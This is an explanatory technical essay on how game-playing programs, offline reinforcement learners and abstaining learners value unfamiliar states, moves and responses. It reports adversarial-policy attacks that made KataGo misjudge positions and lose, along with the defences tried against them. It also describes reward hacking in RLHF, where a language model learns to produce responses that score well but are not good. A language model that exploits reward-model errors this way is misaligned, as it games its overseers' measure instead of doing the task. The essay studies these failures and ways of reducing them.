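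AlphaZero labels chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length as draws. DeepMind's pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program copied in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), sets the limit at 512 moves. Suppose that 100 training games pass through one kind of slow endgame, and the player to move wins 60, loses 20 and reaches the limit in 20. The average label is 0.40, which corresponds to an expected score of 70%. If that player would have won all 20 unfinished games, the average would have been 0.60, or 80%. The network learns the lower figure, which is a well-posed target but describes chess with a move limit.

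### Moves that the search has not tried

Before each move, both programs run many simulations: 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. A simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then adds that value to the average for every move along the line. At each position on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest

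Q + cP√N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gives the move before any search, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for promising moves with few visits. An untried move has no values to average, so its Q is 0/0 and the programmer has to supply a default. After one visit, the network's evaluation of the new position replaces this default.

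AlphaGo Zero gives untried moves a value (Q) of 0, which means a 50% chance of winning on its scale from −1 to 1. Accounts of AlphaZero conflict. The 2017 paper describes its search as identical to AlphaGo Zero's except where stated, which implies 50% again. The pseudocode also returns 0 for an untried move, but it computes the opponent's value as 1 minus the player's, so its scale runs from 0 to 1 and 0 is a loss. Lc0 (2018) took the pseudocode to mean that AlphaZero treated untried moves as lost, while Lc0's later primer gives the default as a draw. The pseudocode supports the first reading, though it may differ from the program DeepMind ran. In the same pseudocode, an untrained network values every position at 0.5, so the search treats positions that network has evaluated as even but those it has not yet reached as lost.

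Lc0 starts from the value of the parent, the position in which the player is choosing a move, and subtracts an amount that depends on the total P of the moves already tried. It does this because the search usually tries moves with high P first, so the remaining ones are probably worse. KataGo, an open-source Go program, also subtracts from the parent's value.

A single step shows how much the default matters. In this example, values range from 0 to 1, c = 1.25 as in the pseudocode, and a position has had 16 visits, one for its own evaluation and 15 for move A. Move A has P = 0.60, while move B has P = 0.04 and no visits. The bonus is 0.19 for A and 0.20 for B. A's average, which is also the parent's value, is 0.20 if the player is losing and 0.80 if winning, so A's total is 0.39 or 0.99.

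| Default Q for move B | B's total when losing | Next move tried | B's total when winning | Next move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a loss) | 0.20 | A | 0.20 | A |
| 0.50 (even odds) | 0.70 | B | 0.70 | A |
| Parent's value | 0.40 | B | 1.00 | B |
| Parent's value minus 0.10 | 0.30 | A | 0.90 | A |

With a default of even odds, the search tries B only when the player is losing, because 50% is then higher than anything it has found. With the parent-based defaults, the search makes the same choice in both positions. Treating B as a loss delays it but doesn't rule it out, because B's bonus grows with the visits to the position. If there were no other moves, the search would first try B after about 40 visits in the losing position and about 280 in the winning one.

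puct9 (2024), in *What the FPU?*, describes such a pattern in a program for five-in-a-row. Whenever the second player was to move, the search had hundreds of moves with very few visits, usually one each. The programmer suspected the default. The first player has the advantage in this game, so a default of even odds would produce this pattern, but this is one programmer's observation and not a controlled test.

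Although the default is temporary, it can affect what the network learns. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match each move's share of the visits. If the search visits each of 200 poor moves once in a losing position, those visits take up an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, and the network learns to give those moves an eighth of the probability in total. When Lc0 added AlphaZero's settings as options in 2018, its developers expected most of the settings to be useful only after new networks had been trained with them.

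### Confident mistakes in rarely seen positions

The network has to give a value to every position the search reaches, however unfamiliar. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for positions where KataGo's values were badly wrong. They trained an attacking program on many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to the weights of KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies.

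Their first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, that territory then did not count, and the attacker won 99.9% of games. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A second attacker, trained against the protected version, found a weakness in KataGo's play. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker took 14% as much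 computation to train as KataGo and loses to human amateurs, so it did not win through general skill. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

In these losses, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo's estimate can stay high many moves after its position has become hopeless. A forecast of 99% in a lost game has a Brier score of 0.98, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Such errors would have little effect on KataGo's average Brier score over its own training games if those games seldom contained large rings.

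A cautious estimate could have helped only if KataGo had recognised the rings as unfamiliar. If it had then valued them at 50%, it would have avoided them whenever it had a clearly winning alternative. But when it was losing, the same estimate would have made the rings attractive, as the even-odds default did for move B. Researchers tested defences meant to make the network's values correct in more positions, not to make it report uncertainty.

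KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, starting with 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later networks and a more intensive defence. They trained a version of KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, they trained it to beat the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against it.

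| Defended version | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
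| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences made some attacks harder. The attacker in the last row won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than against new ones, and the new rings differed in ways that a human player could easily handle.

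Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The new program played at a professional level, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it was still vulnerable to the original ring attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only itself may explore few unusual positions, but they did not test this. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not show how vulnerable KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks are.

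### When the cards are hidden

KataGo's estimate was wrong about something definite, because the rules of Go determine who wins a position with perfect play. In poker, the cards and chips alone may not determine a position's value. Suppose a bettor holds an ace or a queen, the program holds a king, and the higher card wins. The pot contains 2 chips and the bettor bets 2 more. The program can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. Calling gains 4 chips against a queen and loses 2 against an ace. If the program assigns probability b to the queen, calling has an expected value of 4b − 2(1 − b) = 6b − 2 chips, so the program should call when b is above 1/3.

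Now suppose the bettor holds the queen. The bet gains 2 chips if the program folds and loses 2 if it calls. The value of the bet is therefore +2 if b is slightly below 1/3 and −2 if b is slightly above. The cards and chips are the same in both cases, so a value network whose only inputs are the cards and chips has no single correct number to learn.

ReBeL, a poker program that Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020, adds the beliefs to the position. Its network takes as input a public belief state, which consists of everything both players can see and the probability of each hidden hand, given the players' strategies. In the example, this is the pot, the bet and b. The state is worth 6b − 2 to the program when b is above 1/3 and 0 otherwise. Each b has exactly one value, and the value does not jump at 1/3, so it is a well-posed target even though the queen's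 value is not.

More generally, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, every public belief state has a unique value when both players follow equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. ReBeL can therefore learn from self-play much as AlphaZero does. It searches a few moves ahead, uses the network to value the states where the search stops, and trains the network on the result. Brown and colleagues reported superhuman play in two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. However, the network needs a much larger input, which includes a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that each player could hold. In games with far more possibilities for what each player is hiding, this list of probabilities becomes too long to use.

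A defined value doesn't always determine which action to take. When b is exactly 1/3, folding and calling are both worth 0, so a program that considers only this state could always fold or always call. The bettor could then exploit this by changing when they bet. Suppose the bettor is dealt an ace or a queen with equal probability and can either bet or check, which means comparing cards for the pot of 2 without betting. The table gives the bettor's best result in chips.

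| How often the program calls | With an ace | With a queen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the program never calls, the bettor can bet every queen. If it always calls, the bettor can bet only aces. Either way, the program loses half a chip more per deal than if it calls half the time.

This problem arises when a poker program works out a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and then recomputes the current part in more detail, which researchers call re-solving. In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published a way to do this safely. The program records the most the opponent could earn with each possible hand against the original strategy, and the new strategy must not let the opponent exceed that bound. If the original strategy calls half the time, the bounds are 3 chips with an ace and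 0 with a queen, and the opponent can also earn 0 by checking with the queen. If the new strategy calls with probability c, a bet earns the opponent 2 + 2c with an ace and 2 − 4c with a queen. The ace's bound requires c to be at most 1/2 and the queen's requires it to be at least 1/2, so c must be 1/2.

In larger games the bounds usually leave room for improvement. They guarantee that the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the original, even if the program's beliefs about the opponent's hand are wrong. The bounds are loose if the original strategy is poor. ReBeL doesn't need these bounds. During play it repeats the search it used in training and stops after a random number of steps, so its choices average out to an approximate equilibrium. In the example, some stopping points would lead it to call and others to fold. Brown and colleagues proved that this works if the network's values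 are accurate wherever the search stops. Self-play training did not make KataGo's network this accurate.

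## Lower-bound value estimates in reinforcement learning from fixed data

AlphaZero can check a doubtful value estimate by playing another game, but many learners cannot collect new data. A hospital, for example, cannot let untested software experiment on patients, so software that recommends treatments has to learn from records of what doctors did.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how well that step went. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average total reward it earns. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed log without trying anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as possible uses, because these environments include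 people, who are hard to simulate. The log is incomplete because it records what happened after the actions taken, but not what would have happened after the actions rejected.

### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose a log contains 1,000 trials of action A, which succeeded 600 times, and two trials of action B, which succeeded both times. The averages are 0.60 and 1.00, so an agent that picks the highest average chooses B. But even if B succeeds only 40% of the time, it has a 16% chance of succeeding in both trials.

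The problem grows with the number of actions. If the log contains two trials each of 20 different actions that all succeed 40% of the time, the chance that at least one action succeeded in both trials is about 97%. The agent will therefore almost always choose such an action over A, and succeed 40% of the time instead of 60%. Each average is an unbiased estimate of that action's success rate, but the highest of many averages is usually too high, because the agent is selecting for lucky errors. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the agent's choice and the errors in its estimates, which arises because both come from the same data. An agent that could keep acting would try B again and soon see it fail.

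While AlphaZero's search adds a bonus to moves with few visits, methods for fixed data often subtract a penalty from actions with few trials. Choosing actions by a lower bound on their value is called pessimism. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides such a bound. If n independent trials have an average of m, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true mean is at least

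m − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a one-sided 95% bound, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.

| Action | Trials | Average | Penalty | 95% lower bound | (successes + 1)/(trials + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0/0 | – | 0 | 0.50 |

The formula has no value for the untried action C, so the agent uses 0, the lowest possible reward. The lower bound favours A, but the estimate in the last column, which moves towards the middle, still favours B. B would need eight successes in eight trials to overtake A. If B is better, a pessimistic agent with this log will still choose A and won't learn that B is better.

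Each of these bounds holds with 95% probability on its own. For all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% probability, an agent comparing 20 actions can divide the 5% risk among them. A's penalty then rises from 0.039 to 0.055, and B's rises to 1.22, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards.

### Why one well-covered action is enough

Let Γ(a) be the penalty for action a, and suppose that every average is within its penalty of the true value. The true value of the action the agent chooses is at least that action's lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any other action a. The lower bound of a is its average minus Γ(a), and the average may be too low by as much as Γ(a), so the lower bound is at least the true value of a minus 2Γ(a). The agent therefore does at most 2Γ(a) worse than it would by taking a.

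The only penalty in this guarantee is Γ(a), the penalty of a. An agent that picks the action with the highest average can do worse than a by up to Γ(a) plus the penalty of the action it picked. If it picked B, that limit is too large to be useful, no matter how many trials of A the log contains.

In the example with A and B, if the penalty must bound the error in both directions and for both actions at once, A's penalty is 0.047, so the pessimistic agent does at most 0.09 worse than if it took A. B's penalty exceeds 1, so the agent has no useful guarantee relative to B.

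### Pessimistic value iteration

Most tasks involve a sequence of decisions, where an action affects which states come next. Jin and colleagues extend the argument to such tasks with pessimistic value iteration. The method assumes a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It starts at the last step and works backwards, doing the following for each step h:

1. For every state and action, it uses the log to estimate the reward plus the value already computed for the next state. Researchers call this a backup.
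2. It subtracts a penalty Γ for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. It limits the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
4. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest result and records that result as the state's value, which it uses in the backup for step h − 1.

For example, suppose an agent first chooses between two actions, one known to lead to state M and the other to state N, and neither gives a reward. State M has one action, with 1,000 logged trials averaging 0.60. State N has two, one with two trials averaging 1.00 and one with 400 trials averaging 0.50. Without penalties, N is worth 1.00 and M is worth 0.60, so the agent goes to N. With the 95% lower bounds, the two actions in N are worth 0.13 and 0.44, so N is worth 0.44. M is worth 0.56, so the agent goes to M. In a longer task without penalties, the two lucky trials would also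 raise the value of every earlier state from which the agent could reach N.

Jin and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within its penalty of the correct backup, the value lost compared with the best policy is at most

2 × the sum over steps of E[Γ(state, action)].

The expectation E is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Where the agent can count visits, Γ is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the visit count. The loss therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path, and gaps elsewhere in the log do not increase it.

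Suppose that a task has ten steps with five possible actions at each, and that every sequence of actions leads to a different state. There are about 9.8 million sequences, so a log needs at least that many runs to include them all. But to cover the best policy, it only needs enough runs of one sequence. The agent doesn't have to know in advance which sequence that is. It can also do better than whoever produced the log, if they usually acted badly but sometimes followed the best sequence.

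Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, describe coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning of the optimal value. Researchers often measure coverage as the ratio of how often the policy visits a state and takes a given action there to how often that combination appears in the log. If the policy takes an action in half of its runs and the log contains it in 1% of runs, the ratio is 50. If the log never contains it, the ratio is infinite. Jin and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm's loss depends on this coverage, although their upper and lower bounds on the loss differ by a factor that grows with the number of steps and the number of features describing each state and action.

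The proof also requires recorded rewards and next states to depend only on the recorded state and action. Medical records can violate this requirement. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier than their charts suggested, the drug will appear better than it is. Adding more records like these will shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

Data that covers one policy may also be insufficient when the agent uses a model to generalise between states. Jin and colleagues construct a valid penalty for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists a 2024 counterexample with weaker assumptions, in which the log covers a good policy and the model can represent that policy's values, but no algorithm can solve every such task with a practical amount of data.

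### How large the penalty should be

The penalty needed for a proof may be too large to use in practice. For a task with a limited number of states, the penalty in Jin and colleagues' theorem is proportional to states × actions × steps, divided by √n, where n is the number of visits. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty is 5,000/√n. The total reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty exceeds any possible estimate when there are fewer than 250,000 visits.

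Yin and Wang show that a penalty of H/√n is enough in this setting. For an action with 100 visits and H = 10, this penalty is 1.0. They then replace it with one that depends on how much the outcomes vary. If the reward plus the next state's value has a standard deviation of 0.5, the new penalty for the same action is about 0.5/√100 + 10/100, or 0.15, again without constants and logarithms. For an action with no visits, the penalty is as large as the total possible reward.

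An excessive penalty makes the agent copy the most common action in the log, which it could do without using the rewards. Suppose the log also contains 5,000 trials of a habitual action D, which average 0.50. The 95% lower bounds are 0.56 for A and 0.48 for D. If the designer makes every penalty ten times as large, these estimates fall to 0.21 for A and 0.33 for D. The agent then chooses D because people chose it most often, despite strong evidence in the log that A is better.

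### Lower bounds are poor forecasts

A lower bound is biased by design, so it can guide a choice between actions but makes a poor forecast. The same is true of the worst-case estimate for the unseen board position. If B succeeds half the time, a forecast of 0.13 has an expected Brier score of 0.39, while a forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25. The penalties add up in longer tasks, so an agent that subtracts 0.05 at each of 50 steps reports a total about 2.5 below its average estimate. A manager who compares two policies by their lower bounds may prefer one only because the log contains more data about it.

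A hospital that needs to know how many patients will recover therefore needs a second, unpenalised estimate, which it can check for calibration. Importance sampling can produce one from an old log by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to generate. Jiang and Xie show how this fails over many steps. Their example has one state and two actions, and the logged actions were chosen at random. To predict the result of always taking the first action for 20 steps, importance sampling can use only about one logged run in a million. But the state never changes, so the agent can average the rewards for each action and add up these averages over the 20 steps. Methods that estimate values state by state use this structure.

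When data coverage is poor, neither estimate may be good enough to justify using the new policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reporting an interval for the policy's value and not deploying it until more data are available, which amounts to abstaining on the whole policy.

### Conservative Q-Learning

A neural network may never see the same state twice, so the agent cannot simply count trials. Kumar and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A Q-value is the estimated total reward from taking a given action in a given state, and their method changes the loss used to train these estimates. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which applies the method to teams of agents, writes the extra term as

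α × (average Q of sampled actions − average Q of logged actions).

The sampled actions may be chosen at random, for example. Minimising this term lowers the Q-values of actions that are more common in the sample than in the log, and raises those of actions that are more common in the log. The weight α controls how conservative the result is.

A single state shows the effect. Suppose 90% of logged actions are E and 10% are F, the sample contains both equally, and the ordinary loss is half the squared error. If each action has its own adjustable Q-value, the optimum is

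Q = ordinary estimate − α × (share of sample/share of log − 1).

| Action | Share of log | Ordinary estimate | Q with α = 0.02 | Q with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 90% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| F | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The agent chooses F with the smaller weight and E with the larger one. E's Q-value rises above its ordinary estimate, so the method does not give a lower bound for each action. But the average over the sampled actions falls from 0.75 to 0.57 when α is 0.1.

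This correction depends on each action's share of the log, whereas Hoeffding's bound depends on the number of trials. If the log became 100 times larger with the same shares, the correction would stay the same unless the designer reduced α. For an action that never appears in the log, the extra term keeps lowering Q, and no recorded reward counteracts it. The objective then has no optimum, because a lower Q always gives a lower loss. In practice, a network's shared weights and limited training time keep the value finite and determine how low it goes.

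In experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues reported final rewards often two to five times those of earlier offline methods. These results helped make pessimism a standard approach in 2020, before there was a theoretical explanation of why it worked. Later methods have improved on those results.

### When low values hurt later learning

When an agent learns from a log and then continues learning by acting, values that are far too low can hurt its performance, even if they rank the logged actions correctly. Suppose the agent's best action is worth 0.70 but has a Q-value of 0.20. The agent tries a worse action, finds that it is worth 0.40, and switches to it. Its performance drops until it tries the best action again and corrects its Q-value.

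Nakamoto and colleagues designed *Cal-QL* (2023) to prevent this. It uses the extra loss term from Conservative Q-Learning but stops it from pushing Q-values below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the log. If that policy earns 0.50 on average, the best action's Q-value stays at about 0.50 or higher, and an action worth 0.40 no longer looks like an improvement. Nakamoto and colleagues call such values calibrated because their scale is realistic, a weaker requirement than calibration in forecasting. They reported better results than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks that combined learning from a log with later practice.

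Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also try to avoid excessive pessimism. Their method updates each value using recorded rewards from several consecutive steps, rather than just one, before relying on an estimate for the rest. This keeps the values closer to what the logged policy earned. They report consistently better results than one-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks, and prove that their method performs at least as well as the logged policy. They also apply it to agents that continue learning by acting.

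### Rewards that the agent sees rarely or never

A log can contain many states and actions but few rewards. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to the brain. In their data, the device records neural signals every second, but the reward, a score for slowness of movement, is available only every 120 seconds.

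Zhu and colleagues' method learns a lower bound on the reward from the labelled records, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the penalty applies only to the reward, the agent doesn't have to keep bounds valid through a long series of backups. However, the method needs better data coverage, since the labelled records must cover the best policy and all the records together must cover every policy. Zhu and colleagues report that its policy earns a higher total reward than the alternatives in the brain-stimulation application.

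In some tasks, the reward for an action is never visible, even to an agent that can try the action any number of times. Researchers model these tasks as monitored Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a monitor, such as a human supervisor or a sensor, that determines whether the agent sees the reward, but hidden rewards still count toward the agent's total.

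Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake, UP leads to gold bars, and LEFT leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees the result of LEFT. Many reward functions fit everything the agent can observe, and whether LEFT or UP is best depends on which one is true. To define a single objective, Kazemipour and colleagues assume that every reward the agent can never observe has the lowest possible value. The best policy under this assumption, called the minimax-optimal policy, takes UP even if LEFT leads to the treasure.

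How much reward the agent loses by being this cautious depends on the reward values. In a larger test environment from the same paper, a snake gives a reward of −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1. LEFT then has a higher average reward than UP only if the chance of treasure is above 92%, so avoiding LEFT is reasonable under most beliefs about that chance. If a snake gave only −1, the threshold would be 55%, and the worst-case rule would more often reject LEFT when it was the better choice on average. Unlike an agent with a human mentor, this agent cannot ask what LEFT does.

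The assumption also does not always select a single policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. This happens when the agent never sees any reward. In that case, if all unseen rewards take the same lowest value and every run has the same length, all policies have the same worst-case value from the task itself, so the assumption gives no reason to prefer one.

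An agent that is pessimistic from the start may never discover that a reward is observable. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of training run. In one, the agent follows its pessimistic estimates for rewards it has never seen. In the other, it seeks out those rewards to check whether it can observe them. Their bound on the time this takes grows as the chance of observing a reward shrinks. If a sensor reveals a reward 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as for a sensor that always works.

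Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with Directed-E², the best earlier method, on 48 benchmark tasks. Their algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In a separate maze with unobservable rewards, it learned to avoid the cells where the monitor hid the reward, while Directed-E² kept visiting them. But the hidden rewards in those cells were −10, the value that the worst-case rule assumes, so the test could not measure how much the rule hurts performance when its assumption is wrong. They also note that Directed-E² would eventually learn the same policy if it started from pessimistic values.

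### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared. The language model can learn to produce other responses that score well but aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. As with action B, choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high.

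The effect appears in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw that the reward model wrongly scores above all unflawed responses. With one response, the user gets a flawed answer 1% of the time. With 100 responses, at least one is flawed 63% of the time, and the system then returns a flawed one.

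*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score that is small for the language model's typical responses and large for unusual ones. The penalty function is trained only on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The experiments apply it to harder mathematics and to a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and compare the reward model and the penalty separately and together. This is a demanding test because the penalty must detect suspicious answers to kinds of question that were not in its training data. Such a penalty also lowers the score of an answer that is unusual because it is better than the rest.

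Another approach trains several reward models and is cautious when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules for combining the scores are versions of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward, the pessimistic score is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards and β sets the degree of caution. In the training objective, β is also the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original language model. For example, suppose all the reward models give response 1 a score of 0.60, while half give response 2 a score of 1.00 and half give it 0.30.

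| β | Response 1 | Response 2 | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the mean) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Close to 0 (the lowest score) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |

A third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It approximates the same formula when the penalty is variance/(2β), and gives response 2 a score of 0.53 when β is 0.5.

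*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, aiming to make its scores safe to maximise without a separate penalty for moving away from the original language model. According to the paper, too much pessimism undervalues good policies and excludes them during training, just as the larger penalty excluded action A.

Reward models also lack a natural minimum score. The success rate of an untried action cannot be below 0, but the comparisons between responses used to train a reward model determine only differences in score. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the designer has to decide how low to score an unfamiliar response.

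Disagreement between reward models does not reliably show where they are wrong, because models trained on the same comparisons may share errors, as the eight image-labelling networks did. If every model gives a flawed response a score of 1.00, the pessimistic score is also 1.00, whatever the value of β.

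## Learners that must answer correctly or say "I don't know"

A pessimistic agent still acts in every state, and it can be badly wrong if its penalties are too small. Some learning theorists have set a stricter requirement, under which the learner must not give wrong answers and may say "I don't know" only rarely. The simplest methods that meet this requirement keep every rule that could still be true and answer only when all of those rules agree. Unlike Chow's rule, they need no estimate of the probability of being right.

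### Reliable and useful learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means to learn a yes-or-no rule from random examples. With high probability, the learner must output a rule that is right on nearly all inputs from the source of the examples, but the rule may be wrong without warning on the rest. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a stricter standard by requiring the learner to be both reliable and useful. A learner is reliable if the program it produces says "yes" only when the true answer is yes, and "no" only when it is no. A program that always says "I don't know" meets this condition, so a useful learner's program must, with probability at least 1 − δ, say "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the source.

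One example is a simplified version of the American tax rules for who counts as a taxpayer's dependent. A learner is unlikely to have seen the case of an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, so it should answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

The learner does this by keeping every candidate rule that fits all the examples, a set called the version space. If the true rule was among the original candidates, correct examples can't eliminate it, so any answer that all the remaining candidates agree on must be right.

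A short calculation shows what reliability costs. A candidate that differs from the true rule on more than a share s of inputs survives m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − s)^m, which is less than e^(−sm). With K candidates, all such rules are gone with probability at least 1 − δ once

m ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ))/s.

Each remaining candidate then differs from the truth on at most a share s of inputs, so the learner abstains on at most a share Ks of inputs. For 100 candidates, with ε and δ both 5%, s must be 0.0005, and the learner needs about 15,200 examples. A learner that only has to meet Valiant's definition can output any one surviving candidate, so it can use s = 0.05 and needs about 152 examples.

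A complicated rule has too many candidates to list, so Rivest and Sloan assume a teacher who divides the rule into simple steps and teaches one step per lesson. Their tax rule has seven steps, such as "the person is my child or my parent". The learner keeps a separate list of candidates for each step. If the candidates for any step give different answers for a person, the learner says "I don't know" and can ask the teacher for more help with that step.

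### The KWIK framework

The limit on abstentions in Rivest and Sloan's definition applies only to inputs from the original source. An agent that explores has no fixed source, because its own choices determine what it encounters next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, therefore let an adversary choose the inputs. Learning in their framework, known as KWIK, works as follows:

1. The learner receives a class of hypotheses H, an accuracy ε and an allowed failure probability δ. The adversary chooses the true function from H.
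2. At each step, the adversary chooses an input, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know".
3. Every prediction must be within ε of the true value. A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. After saying "I don't know", the learner sees the true value or a noisy observation of it. After a prediction, it sees nothing.
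5. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run is.

Li and colleagues illustrate the purpose of such learners with an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a goal. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights, which the agent does not know, are 1, 2 and 0. On its first trip, which costs 13 in total, the agent finds that roads with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these costs exactly. Another route costs only 12, but its estimated cost under those weights is 14, so an agent that relies on them never tries it.

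A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The data do not determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), which is part of the cheaper route. The agent assumes for now that this cost is zero, takes the route and discovers that it is better. This optimism works here because the agent can travel again and loses little from a bad trip.

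### Answering only when all surviving hypotheses agree

The enumeration algorithm is the simplest general method for a finite class without noise. For each input, it computes the output of every remaining hypothesis. If they all agree, it gives their answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees the true value and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the initial number of hypotheses.

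Suppose a bar has 12 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. There are 4,096 possible groups but only 132 ways to choose the two people, so the learner abstains at most 131 times. It can answer immediately for some groups. For example, if all 12 customers are present, there will be no fight, because the peacemaker must be among them.

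With 1,024 hypotheses, the algorithm may abstain up to 1,023 times. It reaches this limit when learning which one of 1,024 codes opens a lock. The learner must abstain on each new code until it has seen the right one or ruled out all the others, and the adversary can present the 1,023 wrong codes first. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong, which happens only once. More generally, a learner that follows the majority of surviving hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes with any class of 1,024, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

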